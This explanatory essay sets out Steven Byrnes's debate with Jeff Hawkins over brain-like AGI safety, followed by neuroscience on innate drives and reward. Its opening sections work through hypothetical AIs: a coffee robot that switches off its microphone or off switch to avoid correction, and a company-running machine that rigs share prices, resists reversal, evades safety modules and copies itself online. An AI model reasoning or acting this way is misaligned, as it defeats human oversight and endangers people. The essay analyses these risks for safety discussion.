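This arrangement can go wrong in two ways. First, the rule the engineers wrote may differ from what they wanted, which Byrnes calls *outer misalignment*. He imagines a company that puts a machine in charge, and whose lawyers insist that the machine's judge reward only a higher share price. For a year or two, the machine makes good business decisions. Then it becomes clever enough to break into the stock exchange's computers and set the price itself, and it starts working to stop anyone from undoing this.

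Byrnes calls the other failure *inner misalignment*, in which the stored values drift away from how the judge's own rule would rate the real outcomes. His example is Hawkins, who describes in the book how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and is in favour of doing so. Hawkins's old brain supplied his motives, and his neocortex is now planning to overrule them. Byrnes finds it odd that Hawkins can look forward to this and still not see what could go wrong when engineers install a similar judge in a machine.

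One reader of the review suggested a judge between the two kinds, a large neural network that engineers train to recognise good and bad plans. Such a network could be complicated without having motives. This seems right, and it makes the choice less stark than Byrnes made it in his review. Byrnes was open to the idea, but asked how anyone would train the network, and whether they would give it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it. A network trained this way would still only approximate what its makers want, and a cortex that searches for highly rated plans will tend to find those the network rates too highly.

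Byrnes says he doesn't know whether a good judge is possible. He objects that Hawkins treats this unsolved problem as a routine design decision.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Hawkins replies that designers would never build a machine that obeys the first request and ignores later ones. Byrnes answers with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written about controlling AI. Suppose a robot wants only to fetch a cup of coffee. On its way to the coffee machine, it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead.

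1. The robot's neocortex predicts what will happen. The owner will give the new order, the robot will then want to fetch tea, and it will never deliver the coffee.
2. The judge rates this prediction by its present rule, which counts only coffee. The rating is poor.
3. The neocortex looks for other plans. One is to switch off the microphone, in which case the robot will not hear the order and will deliver the coffee.
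4. The judge rates this plan highly, and the robot switches off its microphone.

Ignoring its owner is an instrumental goal that nobody designed into the robot. The robot adopted it because ignoring her makes the coffee more likely to arrive. Let *p* be the chance that the coffee arrives if the robot keeps listening to her, and *q* the chance if it doesn't. A judge that counts only coffee will prefer a robot that ignores her whenever *q* is greater than *p*, however small the difference.

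The same reasoning applies to an off switch, because the robot can't deliver coffee while it is off. It also applies to many other goals, so writers on AI safety expect machines with very different goals to share instrumental ones, such as to keep running, to keep their present goals and to make copies of themselves. They call this *instrumental convergence* and usually credit the idea to Steve Omohundro. The robot doesn't need to fear death to have these instrumental goals, so leaving out the amygdala doesn't prevent them.

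Hawkins has objected that people don't behave like this. He says he might pursue something aggressively, but if someone asked him to stop, he would say OK. Byrnes agrees that a robot will follow a new goal once it has one. The danger comes earlier, while the robot still has the old goal and can see the change coming. A novelist halfway through her masterpiece does not want to die before finishing it, and for the same reason she would refuse brain surgery that took away her wish to write.

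Another objection, from some followers of Hawkins's work, is that a truly intelligent machine would know too much about the world to put the coffee ahead of its owner. But Hawkins's own argument undermines this. If the neocortex is a map, then knowledge of what the owner wants is just another part of the map, and making that part more accurate doesn't make the robot care about her wishes.

Byrnes thinks it too strong to say that a machine will *always* find a way to stop people from interfering. To do that, the machine needs some foresight and has to know about itself and its switch. A goal such as "do what the person in charge wants" might well lead it to leave the switch alone. Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for a goal of that kind, or at least for "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise". But he expects installing goals to be gradual and error-prone, and if most of the wrong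 goals close to the intended one lead a machine to protect itself, a small error could be serious.

### Safeguards and limited resources

In a chapter called "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", Hawkins gives two further reasons for confidence. One is that he expects designers to build in safety features, which he compares to his car's automatic brakes. The car normally does what he tells it to do, but it overrides him and brakes when he is about to hit something.

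Byrnes favours such features, especially while a machine is new and still making mistakes. He gives the example of a module that stops a machine from copying its own code. If the module is simple, and the machine is cleverer than the module and wants to copy itself, the machine will look for a way round it, whereas a car doesn't try to get round its brakes. Byrnes sees two ways to keep the module working. Either the machine has motives that make it approve of the module, which again requires a good judge, or the engineers make the module so secure that the machine can't defeat it. For the second, he cites a proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues that involves several airtight boxes and Faraday cages, which are metal enclosures that block radio signals. That might work, but it is a much bigger project than automatic braking.

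Hawkins's other reason is that a machine would need enormous resources to prevent all human efforts to stop it. It would have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport. He considers whether a machine could use blackmail instead, for instance if it controlled nuclear weapons, and points out that people already guard against other people doing this. No single person controls the whole internet, and it takes several people to launch a missile.

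This is a fair answer to the idea that one coffee robot could bring down civilisation. It is less convincing about a machine that runs a company and has been given money, staff and suppliers by its owners. In Byrnes's scenario, that machine copies itself across the internet and hires freelancers for odd jobs that together produce a pandemic virus. Any of the scenario's many steps might fail, but a machine could do serious harm without completing them all. Hawkins's condition concerns only a machine that nobody can stop.

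Both of Hawkins's reasons also concern what people will do around the machine, so their strength doesn't depend on whether the neocortex has goals.

### What Hawkins has said since

He has mostly repeated his position. In July 2021, he discussed the alignment problem with the podcaster Sam Harris in *The Future of Intelligence*. The blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI* reports him as saying that an intelligent machine will be much like a smart computer unless people put bad things in it, and that people could make bad cars but don't. He also said that he thinks about the danger a lot and doesn't want to do something stupid. The comparison with cars works only if designers can recognise a bad part, but the coffee robot was given only the goal of fetching coffee, which looks harmless.

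Interviewed by Sima in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’* after the release of ChatGPT, Hawkins named misinformation and warfare as risks of AI but saw no direct threat to human survival. He referred to his book for the reasons.

His remarks on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025 come closer to Byrnes's view. He repeats that the neocortex has no goals of its own, but says that engineers have to embed it in something else. Someone also has to assign its goals separately, he says, and people need to be careful about that. He still dismisses as nonsense the idea that such machines could run away and take over the world. He and Byrnes now agree on where the danger would come from but disagree on how hard it is to avoid.

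Viviane Clay, who directs the Thousand Brains Project, holds the same view. In *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, forum user markellingsen worried that the project's AI might turn out amoral. Clay replied that this was like asking whether a map has ethics. She said that what people do with the models is up to them, and that nobody worries that a calculator is immoral.

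Her answer fits the system as it was in 2025, when it learned the shapes of cups and bowls by moving small sensors over them and could not yet do much to the objects it recognised. But the project plans for the system to do more. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe it as a sensorimotor *agent*, and the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* names robotics as its most natural application.

Hole's tool stays safe partly by asking a person whenever it is unsure what people want. Hawkins hopes for robots that could repair a broken tool on Mars by themselves, using a nail clipper if they had no screwdriver. With nobody there to ask, these robots would need their own way to judge which plan to choose.

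## The view that circuits beneath the cortex set what a brain-like learner wants

Hawkins's Mars robots would need something to evaluate their plans. Byrnes thinks evolution has already built a system that does this into the human brain, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that it works without understanding what it evaluates. He explains how in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series he first published in 2022 and revised in 2026.

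His central claim is that these innate circuits compute a *reward function*, a rule that determines how much reward each situation or thought produces, and that all human desires, including those for lunch and for justice, come from it directly or indirectly.

### What learns and what is innate

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to the *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He thinks these parts learn from scratch, meaning that their learning rules and rough layout are innate, but their outputs early in life are random and useless to the animal. The outputs become useful as experience adjusts billions or trillions of parameters, which most neuroscientists take to be synapse strengths.

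Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than plasticity. As Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, nearly every computer program has variables that change, such as the score in a video game. Innate circuits can likewise change during life even if they were never blank.

The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the remaining 10% or less. Byrnes compares its contents to the dull parts of tax software, such as the rule that attaches a certain form if the taxpayer lives in California. The brain's rules are more like "when cold, get goosebumps" or "to vomit, contract these muscles and release these hormones". Some act on the body directly, while others send signals that train the learning subsystem.

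This division explains why the brain processes sights and smells twice. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a bird about to catch a mouse, so a mouse is safer if it runs from such shapes from birth. But the genome can't connect the running circuit to the visual cortex's "bird" neurons, because the visual cortex hasn't yet learned about birds and nobody could predict which neurons will represent them. The steering subsystem therefore has its own crude vision, in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus.

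The same problem is much worse for abstract ideas such as exam grades, which the steering subsystem has no way to represent.

### One decision, step by step

It is half past three on a Friday. The cook has eaten nothing since breakfast, and there is one bowl of soup left in the pot. On Byrnes's model, this is what happens next:

1. Her cortex produces a thought, *I'll eat that soup now*. (Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, so it includes the sight of the pot.)
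2. Learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, estimate what will follow. Each predicts one signal in the steering subsystem. One predicts a salty taste within seconds, another predicts saliva, and one in the striatum guesses how good the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its *valence*.
3. The steering subsystem applies its innate rules to these predictions and to what it senses for itself, such as the state of her blood sugar. It sets the actual valence, and it may also start the saliva flowing.
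4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists, sends her hand towards a spoon and brings up further thoughts. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.
5. She tastes the soup. The steering subsystem now has the real signals, and any error corrects the predictor that made it. If somebody has salted the soup twice, the same thought will score lower next time.

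Byrnes compares the set of predictions to a scorecard. Each person's cortex learns its own concepts, but the genome fixes the scorecard's headings, so they are the same for everyone. An innate rule can therefore refer to the heading "salt soon" but not to soup, which is a learned concept.

Before the cook picks up the spoon, she remembers that the new apprentice hasn't eaten either. Her new thought, *I'll give him the soup*, gets its own scorecard. Byrnes thinks people compare such options largely one after another, because each thought involves most of the cortex. If giving the soup away scores worse than eating it, the earlier thought comes back. Brain recordings suggest that rats at a fork in a maze do something similar, imagining one route and then the other.

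In step 3, the steering subsystem can accept the striatum's guess or override it. Byrnes's example of an override is the Dead Sea salt experiment, in which animals learned to expect an unpleasantly salty taste and later became salt-deficient. In his interpretation, the learned guess was still that something bad was coming, but innate circuits combined the expectation of salt with the body's lack of it and made the prospect attractive.

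When there is no override, the parts that learn supply the information about what is worth doing. One reader suggested this to Byrnes, who more or less agreed. Innate circuits could therefore be the original source of a desire without contributing much to it day to day.

Byrnes compares the two subsystems to interlocking gears and warns against picturing them as two people in one head. The steering subsystem does not plan for the future, even for its own survival. If the cook thought about having her hypothalamus surgically altered, and the thought produced a good scorecard, her steering subsystem would approve it.

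### How the predictors learn

The simplest rule for correcting a guess is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where *V* is the present guess, *r* is the reward that actually arrives, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one experience moves the guess.

The four-year-old in her grandmother's kitchen starts with no expectations, so *V* is 0. If each dumpling gives her a reward of 6 and α is 0.5, the first dumpling raises *V* to 0 + 0.5 × (6 − 0) = 3. The second raises it to 4.5 and the third to 5.25. Each dumpling halves the remaining error, so the next one surprises her less and she learns less from it.

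She also has to learn to value things that earn no reward themselves, such as walking to the kitchen door. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes relates his model to *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in AI that handles this by counting the value of what comes next as part of the target:

V(now) ← V(now) + α(r + V(next) − V(now))

On her first visit, the door gains no value because she doesn't yet value the dumpling behind it. On the second visit, the dumpling is worth 3, so the door rises to 1.5. On the third, the dumpling is worth 4.5 and the door rises to 3. Value spreads backwards in this way from the dumpling to the door and, given enough years, to more distant steps towards food, such as earning a catering certificate.

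These formulas are textbook simplifications. Textbooks usually assume reward depends on the situation and the action, but Byrnes thinks that in brains it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

They do help with the reduced copy of the cook, which has lost its hypothalamus. If a reward stops but the learning rule keeps running with *r* at 0, a value of 5.25 falls to about 2.6, then 1.3, and the desire fades. If the predictor instead receives its own output as the target, the error is always zero and the value stays at 5.25. So on this model, the reduced copy's wish to cook might fade within weeks or never, depending on what signal replaces the one from the hypothalamus.

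### Three plans for nine tins

An invented example shows how much can depend on the reward function. A brain-like learner and a stranger are snowed in with nine tins of food. The learner found eight and the stranger has one. The learner can share its eight equally, hoard them, or keep them and take the ninth by force. For each plan, it predicts how much food it will get, how much distress it will cause the stranger, and how much approval or disapproval will follow. The full reward function is food minus distress plus approval.

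| Plan | Food | Stranger's distress | Approval | Score with all terms | Score without distress | Score for food alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 | 2 | **6** | 6 | 4 |
| Hoard | 8 | 3 | −1 | 4 | **7** | 8 |
| Take by force | 9 | 8 | −4 | −3 | 5 | **9** |

The learner shares when its score includes all the terms. It hoards without the distress term, and it takes the ninth tin by force if only food counts. If there are no terms, every plan scores 0 and the learner has no preference among them. Byrnes makes the same point about MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and video games. If its reward were always 0, it would produce random outputs forever.

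The learner makes the same predictions in every case, including how much the stranger will suffer when the learner takes the tin. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes the same gap between knowing and caring in high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer quiz questions about what is honourable but aren't moved by the answers.

The distress term isn't enough by itself, either. If only the approval term is missing, sharing scores 4 and hoarding scores 5. A gradual loss of sympathy can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. The learner still shares when distress counts for half as much as before, but it starts hoarding when distress counts for less than a third as much. An approximate copy of a brain could therefore behave well in every test and still be close to such a threshold.

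The numbers aren't proof of how real brains work, because real brains don't simply add up three quantities. Byrnes says even a phrase like "pain is bad" is shorthand for innate circuits that trigger and block one another.

### How a circuit could respond to someone else's pain

The example assumes an innate term for the stranger's distress, but the steering subsystem has no concept of a stranger. Everything a person knows is in the cortex as unlabeled learned patterns, and the pattern for "he has just insulted me" somehow has to set off an innate reaction. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*.

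He offers a solution in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Its main ingredients, Byrnes writes, are crude visual detectors in the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and signals from the brainstem that capture attention and adjust the rate of learning. Here is a simplified version of how they could work together when the cook's apprentice burns his hand on the oven door:

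1. Innate detectors respond to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. They signal "person" and draw her attention to him.
2. Her amygdala has learned which patterns in the cortex go with that signal. By now, merely thinking about the apprentice produces it, even when he is at home.
3. Other predictors have learned from her own burns which patterns come before pain. Her cortex represents his burn with some of the same patterns, so those predictors respond to it as well.
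4. Her steering subsystem receives "person" and "pain" together while its own sensors report no injury. An innate rule can attach a negative reward to that combination.

Nothing in the rule refers to apprentices or ovens. It needs only two headings on the scorecard and a signal from the skin.

But the cook's own hand doesn't hurt, so the usual correction ought to teach her predictors that other people's burns are false alarms. After a few years in a kitchen, she would feel nothing when someone else was burned. The brainstem could prevent this by turning the learning rate, α, down to 0 at such moments, so that the error doesn't change her predictors and she keeps responding.

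Byrnes developed the consequences in three posts in 2025, and he summarises the main ideas in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). *Sympathy Reward* is his name for the reward a person gets from thinking a friend feels pleasure, and the negative reward from thinking a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* works the same way in the special case where the other person is thinking about the person getting the reward. It makes people want their friends and idols to like them, admire them and give them credit.

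He thinks both rewards change sign for enemies, so that people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. The same circuits can therefore produce compassion or cruelty, depending on whom they class as a friend. If the learner's circuits class the stranger with one tin as an enemy, and only the distress term changes sign, taking his tin by force scores 9 + 8 − 4 = 13, while sharing still scores 6.

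Byrnes thinks people seek status, avoid blame and follow norms because of one underlying drive to be thought well of, which he calls Approval Reward. He no longer thinks evolution could have made status itself an innate goal, because the idea of status is too abstract for a genome to specify. In his account, the drive extends to audiences who aren't there. People care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, and they sometimes stand up for a principle when they expect everyone around them to despise them for it.

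### From the hypothalamus to a fast day

Byrnes thinks that when a hunger striker fights for freedom, both the wish to eat and the wish for freedom come ultimately from innate drives. He rejects the more natural description, that hunger comes from somewhere low in the brain and reason overrules it. That is also the natural way to describe the cook when she goes without food on a fast day.

Byrnes asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. If freedom matters because it leads to something else, we then have to explain why that matters. He argues that the explanation must eventually reach something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive.

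He also explains why the social drives have an advantage over hunger. To plan a fast, the cook has to think about herself, and people who think about themselves tend to think about how they look to others. Such thoughts bring in pride, so her foresight strengthens the social drives. Hunger has no comparable link to long-term planning.

The regress shows that an agent needs some wants that don't rest on further reasons, but not that an innate circuit must currently support each one. By forty, the cook may keep the fast because a learned value has become strong enough to sustain itself, even if approval first made it strong. Byrnes's model allows for this, since the steering subsystem often accepts the learned guess.

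Byrnes also argues that a cortex without a steering subsystem can learn only what *is* the case, and that nobody can derive what *ought* to be from that alone. The second claim is known as Hume's law, and he notes that not everyone accepts it. He adds that existing learning algorithms, such as MuZero, don't develop concern for others on their own. This is good evidence that a learner of that type needs some source of reward, but much weaker evidence that the human reward function contains a separate ingredient for sympathy, because a few simpler drives might be enough to produce it.

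The theory may also explain too much. If every desire comes from innate drives "directly or indirectly", its defenders can say that any odd desire, such as a passion for collecting bus tickets, came from them indirectly. The claim becomes testable when Byrnes commits to particular circuits, as he does for sympathy.

### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes presents his account of motivation as what he currently believes, and jokes that there is never a consensus in neuroscience. The forum version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* offers a hypothesis about the general form the solution might take. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says his examples are meant to indicate the *kind* of algorithm researchers should look for, and aren't complete or accurate descriptions. He describes his newest ideas about using these drives in machines as badly in need of scrutiny.

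The idea that the cortex learns from scratch has more support, but it too is contested. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists Hawkins and Randall O'Reilly, who co-wrote Jilk's paper on neuromorphic AGI, as likely supporters. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker disagree, because they think evolution has built specialised modules into the cortex. Other opponents speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex resembles a neural network that evolution has already partly trained.

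If the opponents are right, even a blank copy of the cortex might contain some human preferences, and engineers couldn't leave out human motives just by leaving out the hypothalamus. In the discussion of *The “short-term predictor”*, Byrnes considers a smaller departure from his picture, in which predictors begin with some useful innate settings and then learn. He recalls a possible example in the fruit fly, and thinks nearly everything important in his series would still hold if predictors worked this way.

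### What people learn from their culture

Some critics accept that innate drives exist but think Byrnes overstates their role. On their view, a few simple drives get learning started, and almost everything an adult values is a concept learned from other people. A machine that grew up on human culture would then have largely human values, and somebody would have to supply an alien culture to produce a machine with truly alien ones.

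The example of the cook seems to support this. No gene specifies the fast day, and what she means by feeding people well would puzzle a cook from another century. In *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, Narvaez (2014) describes how culture shapes childrearing, and through it children's psychology and biology. She worries that changes in what people consider normal childrearing may be altering the moral sense itself. But she follows Darwin in tracing that sense to parental and social instincts, so her account supports both sides.

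In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes agrees that people from very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. He mentions feral children and the Romanian orphanages as extreme cases of what a bad childhood can do. His account of approval also explains how culture influences what people want. A child who wants the older children to admire her will take up whatever they admire, and eventually take pride in it for its own sake.

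Byrnes and his critics disagree mainly about what a learner without the social drives would take from the same culture. Byrnes expects it to learn what people value, as it might learn the rules of cricket, and to use this knowledge for its own purposes. His critics expect it to adopt many of those values.

Byrnes's best evidence is the high-functioning sociopath, who may share a language, a school and a religion with everyone else and still not care about other people. This suggests that exposure to a culture isn't enough to make someone care, but it is weak evidence about the source of the difference. Byrnes relies partly on a couple of people he has known, and sociopaths may also differ from others in their upbringing or in the parts of the brain that learn.

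*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes another source of concern for other people. To get along with people, we constantly simulate how they will react, and acting on these simulations amounts to a weak drive to fulfil their preferences. Doing what we think a stranger would like often feels nice in itself. If this is right, a machine that simulates people well would already have much of what it needs to care about them.

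Byrnes could reply by asking why it feels nice. A confidence trickster also simulates his victims, probably better than most of us do, and uses the simulation to rob them. So something else seems to make the cook different from the trickster, though it could be simpler than the circuit Byrnes describes.

### Two ways to choose the drives

Byrnes sorts the drives that an artificial steering subsystem could contain into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence. Others are human but unnecessary for intelligence. He puts the social instincts in this second group because people whose social instincts differ widely can all be intelligent. The rest, such as a drive to increase a particular bank balance, have never existed in any animal.

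Curiosity may be necessary only at first. An experienced machine that wants to invent a better solar cell will seek out new information because it has learned that this helps. But a beginner with nothing except curiosity might spend forever finding patterns in clouds, so Byrnes suspects it also needs something to direct its attention to people and language.

He expects builders, by default, to put in the drives that make the machine intelligent, add whatever reward suits their business, and leave out the social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to program. *Two paths forward* describes two better approaches.

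The builders of a *controlled AGI* choose a goal for it, such as designing a solar cell without causing a catastrophe, or doing whatever its supervisor asks. They then use the reward function, and tools for inspecting what the machine has learned, to give it that goal.

To build a *social-instinct AGI*, developers would work out which innate drives produce human social and moral feelings, edit those drives, and install them in the machine. They wouldn't know exactly what goals the machine would end up with. They would base their confidence in it on knowing how those goals had formed, much as people may trust someone's character without knowing what she will want in ten years.

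Byrnes recommends research on both approaches, since builders can combine them. For example, a machine with a specific task might also have human-like sympathy as a safeguard in situations nobody foresaw. He is more hopeful about social instincts, because some people's instincts already lead them to behave well at least some of the time, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled AGI.

But the existence of kind people is only limited reassurance about the machine. Its builders can't predict its behaviour just by looking at people, because it won't be within the normal human range in every respect. It probably won't grow up in a human body among other children, and its builders may understand only part of the human circuitry. Byrnes suggests that a realistic hope might be to find the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of social behaviour. The builders would then have to explain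 in detail how drives and experience combine to form moral feelings, and he says the textbook on this has yet to be written.

Engineers would also want to improve on the original. Byrnes thinks that separate circuits produce compassion and the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering, so engineers could strengthen the first and turn off the second. He expects side effects, however, and other pleasant instincts may be inseparable from unpleasant ones.

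On this view, raising a machine in a loving family would not make up for missing instincts. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and some of those people have lost limbs. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a child responds to kind parents by becoming kind because something in the child is ready to respond that way, and that a machine would do the same only if somebody had designed it to. Byrnes argues that the machine needs both appropriate innate drives and appropriate life experience. He reads Jilk and colleagues as agreeing, since they propose to raise the machine in a family only after installing the drives.

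Byrnes is unsure how long the effects of a good upbringing would last. Children often behave as their parents wish while they live at home, then move to a distant city and find habits that suit them better. A machine that keeps learning might do the same, so he starts by assuming that its drives and environment will matter more in the long run than its childhood. He adds that this is too simple, because a machine might take irreversible steps, such as changing its own code, while its early values still guide it.

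*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* raises a different objection, arguing that an AI's motives need not resemble ours to be safe. They need only produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets in which it could do serious harm. A reliable refusal to deceive anyone would be enough, even if it were strange by human standards and the AI felt nothing like sympathy or shame. The essay concedes that this leaves some worries, for instance that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover.

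If the essay is right, engineers don't need to finish reverse-engineering human kindness before building a safe machine. They would still need a way to instil the reliable refusal, and Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to do that in a brain-like learner. He thinks the dependable honesty people show comes from pride in being honest, and so from Approval Reward.

Anyone who tries to copy these drives will have to find the groups of cells involved and discover what activates them. A list of words such as "sympathy" and "fairness" won't be enough, because Byrnes doesn't expect each word to have its own circuit. In the rodent hypothalamus, researchers have found small groups of cells that coordinate aggression and others that coordinate parenting. Byrnes expects the human hypothalamus to be similar.

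## Which parts of the brain produce wants

Researchers can test whether a group of brain cells produces a want by activating the cells in an animal and seeing whether the want appears, or by destroying them and seeing whether it disappears. Either result is easy to overinterpret. If a mouse eats when an experimenter activates certain cells, those cells can trigger eating, but other cells may normally trigger it. If a mouse stops eating after the cells are destroyed, it may have lost its hunger, feel sick, or be unable to swallow.

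### Switching a want on

The Swiss physiologist Walter Hess discovered that an electric current in a cat's hypothalamus could send the cat into a rage. He called this "sham rage". *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) reports that Hess later admitted he chose the term to stop behaviourists from dismissing his work.

Jaak Panksepp, from whom Hole took his seven basic emotions, was less cautious. He concluded that all mammals share these emotional systems. Electrically stimulating the FEAR system, for example, produces similar reactions in rats, cats and primates. Panksepp capitalized the names to distinguish them from the everyday words. RAGE, FEAR, LUST and PLAY are roughly what they sound like. CARE binds a parent to its young, and PANIC/GRIEF is the distress of an animal that has lost its companions. *Affect before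 diagnosis* describes SEEKING as the urge to explore, forage and pursue goals without yet knowing the outcome.

An animal that runs when the current comes on might not want anything, just as a person doesn't want to kick when a doctor taps the knee. So researchers also tested whether animals would learn to get the current or to avoid it. They learned to get it at some sites and to avoid it at others, so the current works as a reward or a punishment even without food or injury. This is much better evidence of a motive than the running is. Panksepp also infers that the animals have feelings, partly because people report comparable feelings when surgeons stimulate comparable places. Someone who rejects that inference can still accept that the current makes animals seek and avoid things.

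Some of the human cases involve motives that don't sound primitive. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites reports of patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. One patient had déjà vu, which presumably involves memory and therefore regions far from the electrode. Neurons pass signals on, so a feeling that starts at one site may depend on many others.

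Electrical stimulation is also imprecise. *The role of the lateral hypothalamus and orexin in ingestive behavior* describes experiments in which Valenstein and colleagues stimulated the side part of the hypothalamus in rats. Some rats ate, some drank and some tried to mate. When the experimenters took the food away from a rat that ate and left it a water spout, the same current made it drink. When they returned the food, the rat divided its time between eating and drinking. From the first session alone, an observer would have concluded that the current had activated a hunger centre. But the current seems to have produced a more general urge, which the rat learned to direct at whatever was available.

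Newer methods can pick out one type of cell. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte and colleagues made one group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus sensitive to light. These AgRP neurons are named after a chemical they release. When light activated only 800 of them, the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. They ate more if the light reached more neurons, flashed faster or stayed on longer. Unlike Valenstein's rats, they chose food over water, and they did so the first time, with no training. Activating a neighbouring group of neurons made mice eat less and lose weight.

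Experimenters use light to activate AgRP neurons, but the neurons also become active naturally. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* notes that going without food strongly increases their firing in ordinary mice. The paper also found that stimulating the neurons *before* food arrived was enough to make mice eat when it came. The neurons therefore put the mouse in a state in which it will eat when it gets the chance, rather than just triggering the movements of eating. That state is close to what we mean by hunger.

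"Without training" here means only that the mice had never felt the stimulation. They had eaten before and knew what food was, and stimulating the 800 neurons motivated them to use that knowledge.

### Taking the cortex away

If circuits beneath the cortex produce a drive, the drive should survive when the cortex is gone. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) tested this on play in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*. They removed the cortex from newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles. Young rats play by wrestling, and a bout often ends with one rat pinning the other on its back.

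When two rats without a cortex played together, they pinned each other about half as often as intact rats did, and for less time. But their play looked much the same, they played just as vigorously on a platform that measured movement, and they invited each other to play as often as intact rats did. When the researchers paired a rat without a cortex with an intact one, the two did not differ in how often they pinned each other.

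The fall in pinning probably has more to do with touch and movement than with motivation, since a rat that can't feel its partner on its back wrestles poorly even if it wants to wrestle. Removing only the parietal cortex, which handles touch, cut pinning by 65%, more than removing the whole cortex did. Numbing the front of the back reduced pinning in intact rats and abolished it in rats with parietal damage.

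The rats might have learned to enjoy play in their first weeks, using what remained of their brains. For *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp housed some pups alone from the age of 15 days and tested them after day 24. These pups played as often as others, so the urge seems to need little practice, although they had spent their first two weeks with their mothers and litters.

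Damage beneath the cortex can disrupt play more than damage to the cortex itself. Siviy and Panksepp, in *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, studied 54 young rats and found that damage to one small area of the thalamus, a relay station under the cortex, reduced pinning by 33%, while damage to another reduced it by 73%. But the thalamus also carries touch signals, so here too the rats may have played less because their backs were numb.

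Rats do need the prefrontal cortex to adjust their play to who their partner is and what it is doing, according to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*. Losing cortex also impairs this kind of judgement in other activities. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reviews studies of rats that lost nearly all of their neocortex and still fed, groomed, fought and mated, but often at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

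The closest human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which fluid replaces the cerebral hemispheres. The brainstem, cerebellum and a few other structures remain. Most of these children die in their first year, but Scientific American's *Does Self-Awareness Require a Complex Brain?* reports that some live for years or even decades.

In October 2004, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week in Florida with five families, each with a child aged between one and five who had been born without about 80% of the brain (Bower, 2007, *Consciousness in the Raw*). Some of the children took the initiative, for example by learning to throw a switch that set off a toy. Merker (2007) argued that the brainstem can support purposeful behaviour and a basic form of consciousness, and he connected the children with animals that still pursue goals after surgeons remove the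 cortex.

Since nobody is born wanting to throw switches, these children must have learned that the switch led to something they liked, so what remained of their brains could apparently support a simple learned desire as well as inborn ones. But the sample was only five children, Merker had no comparison group, and he was looking for signs of awareness. A child missing 80% of the brain can also still have scraps of cortex.

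The children and Panksepp's rats grew up without a cortex, so their remaining brain regions may have taken over work they wouldn't normally do. These cases are good evidence that some drives can arise without a cortex, but we can't tell from them how much the cortex contributes to drives in someone who has one.

They also don't show whether Hawkins or Byrnes is right, because both expect hunger and play to survive in the lower parts of the brain. To test that, someone would have to find out what a cortex wants when it has never been connected to those parts, and no animal can live in that condition.

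### Starving beside food

Adult mice starve to death within a few days if their AgRP neurons are destroyed, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*. They may stop eating because they feel sick, rather than because they have lost their hunger. *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System* reports that AgRP neurons normally quiet a part of the hindbrain that receives signals from the tongue and the gut. Without these neurons, that region becomes overactive and the mice stop eating.

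Luquet and colleagues (2005) destroyed the same neurons in newborn mice, and those mice grew up eating almost normally. A young brain can evidently compensate for a loss that kills an adult. If a team deletes the hunger neurons from a copy of the cook's adult brain, it should expect a result closer to what happened in the adult mice. A machine that developed without such neurons from the start might develop another way to regulate its eating, provided it had the other circuits that the newborn mice had.

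In 1995, Zhou and Palmiter bred mice that couldn't make dopamine. The pups suckled at first, but then hardly moved, stopped eating and drinking, and died at about four weeks old with food within reach. When the researchers injected them with L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, the mice became active and ate. Palmiter's laboratory later found that mice without dopamine still preferred sweet water to plain water when they drank at all.

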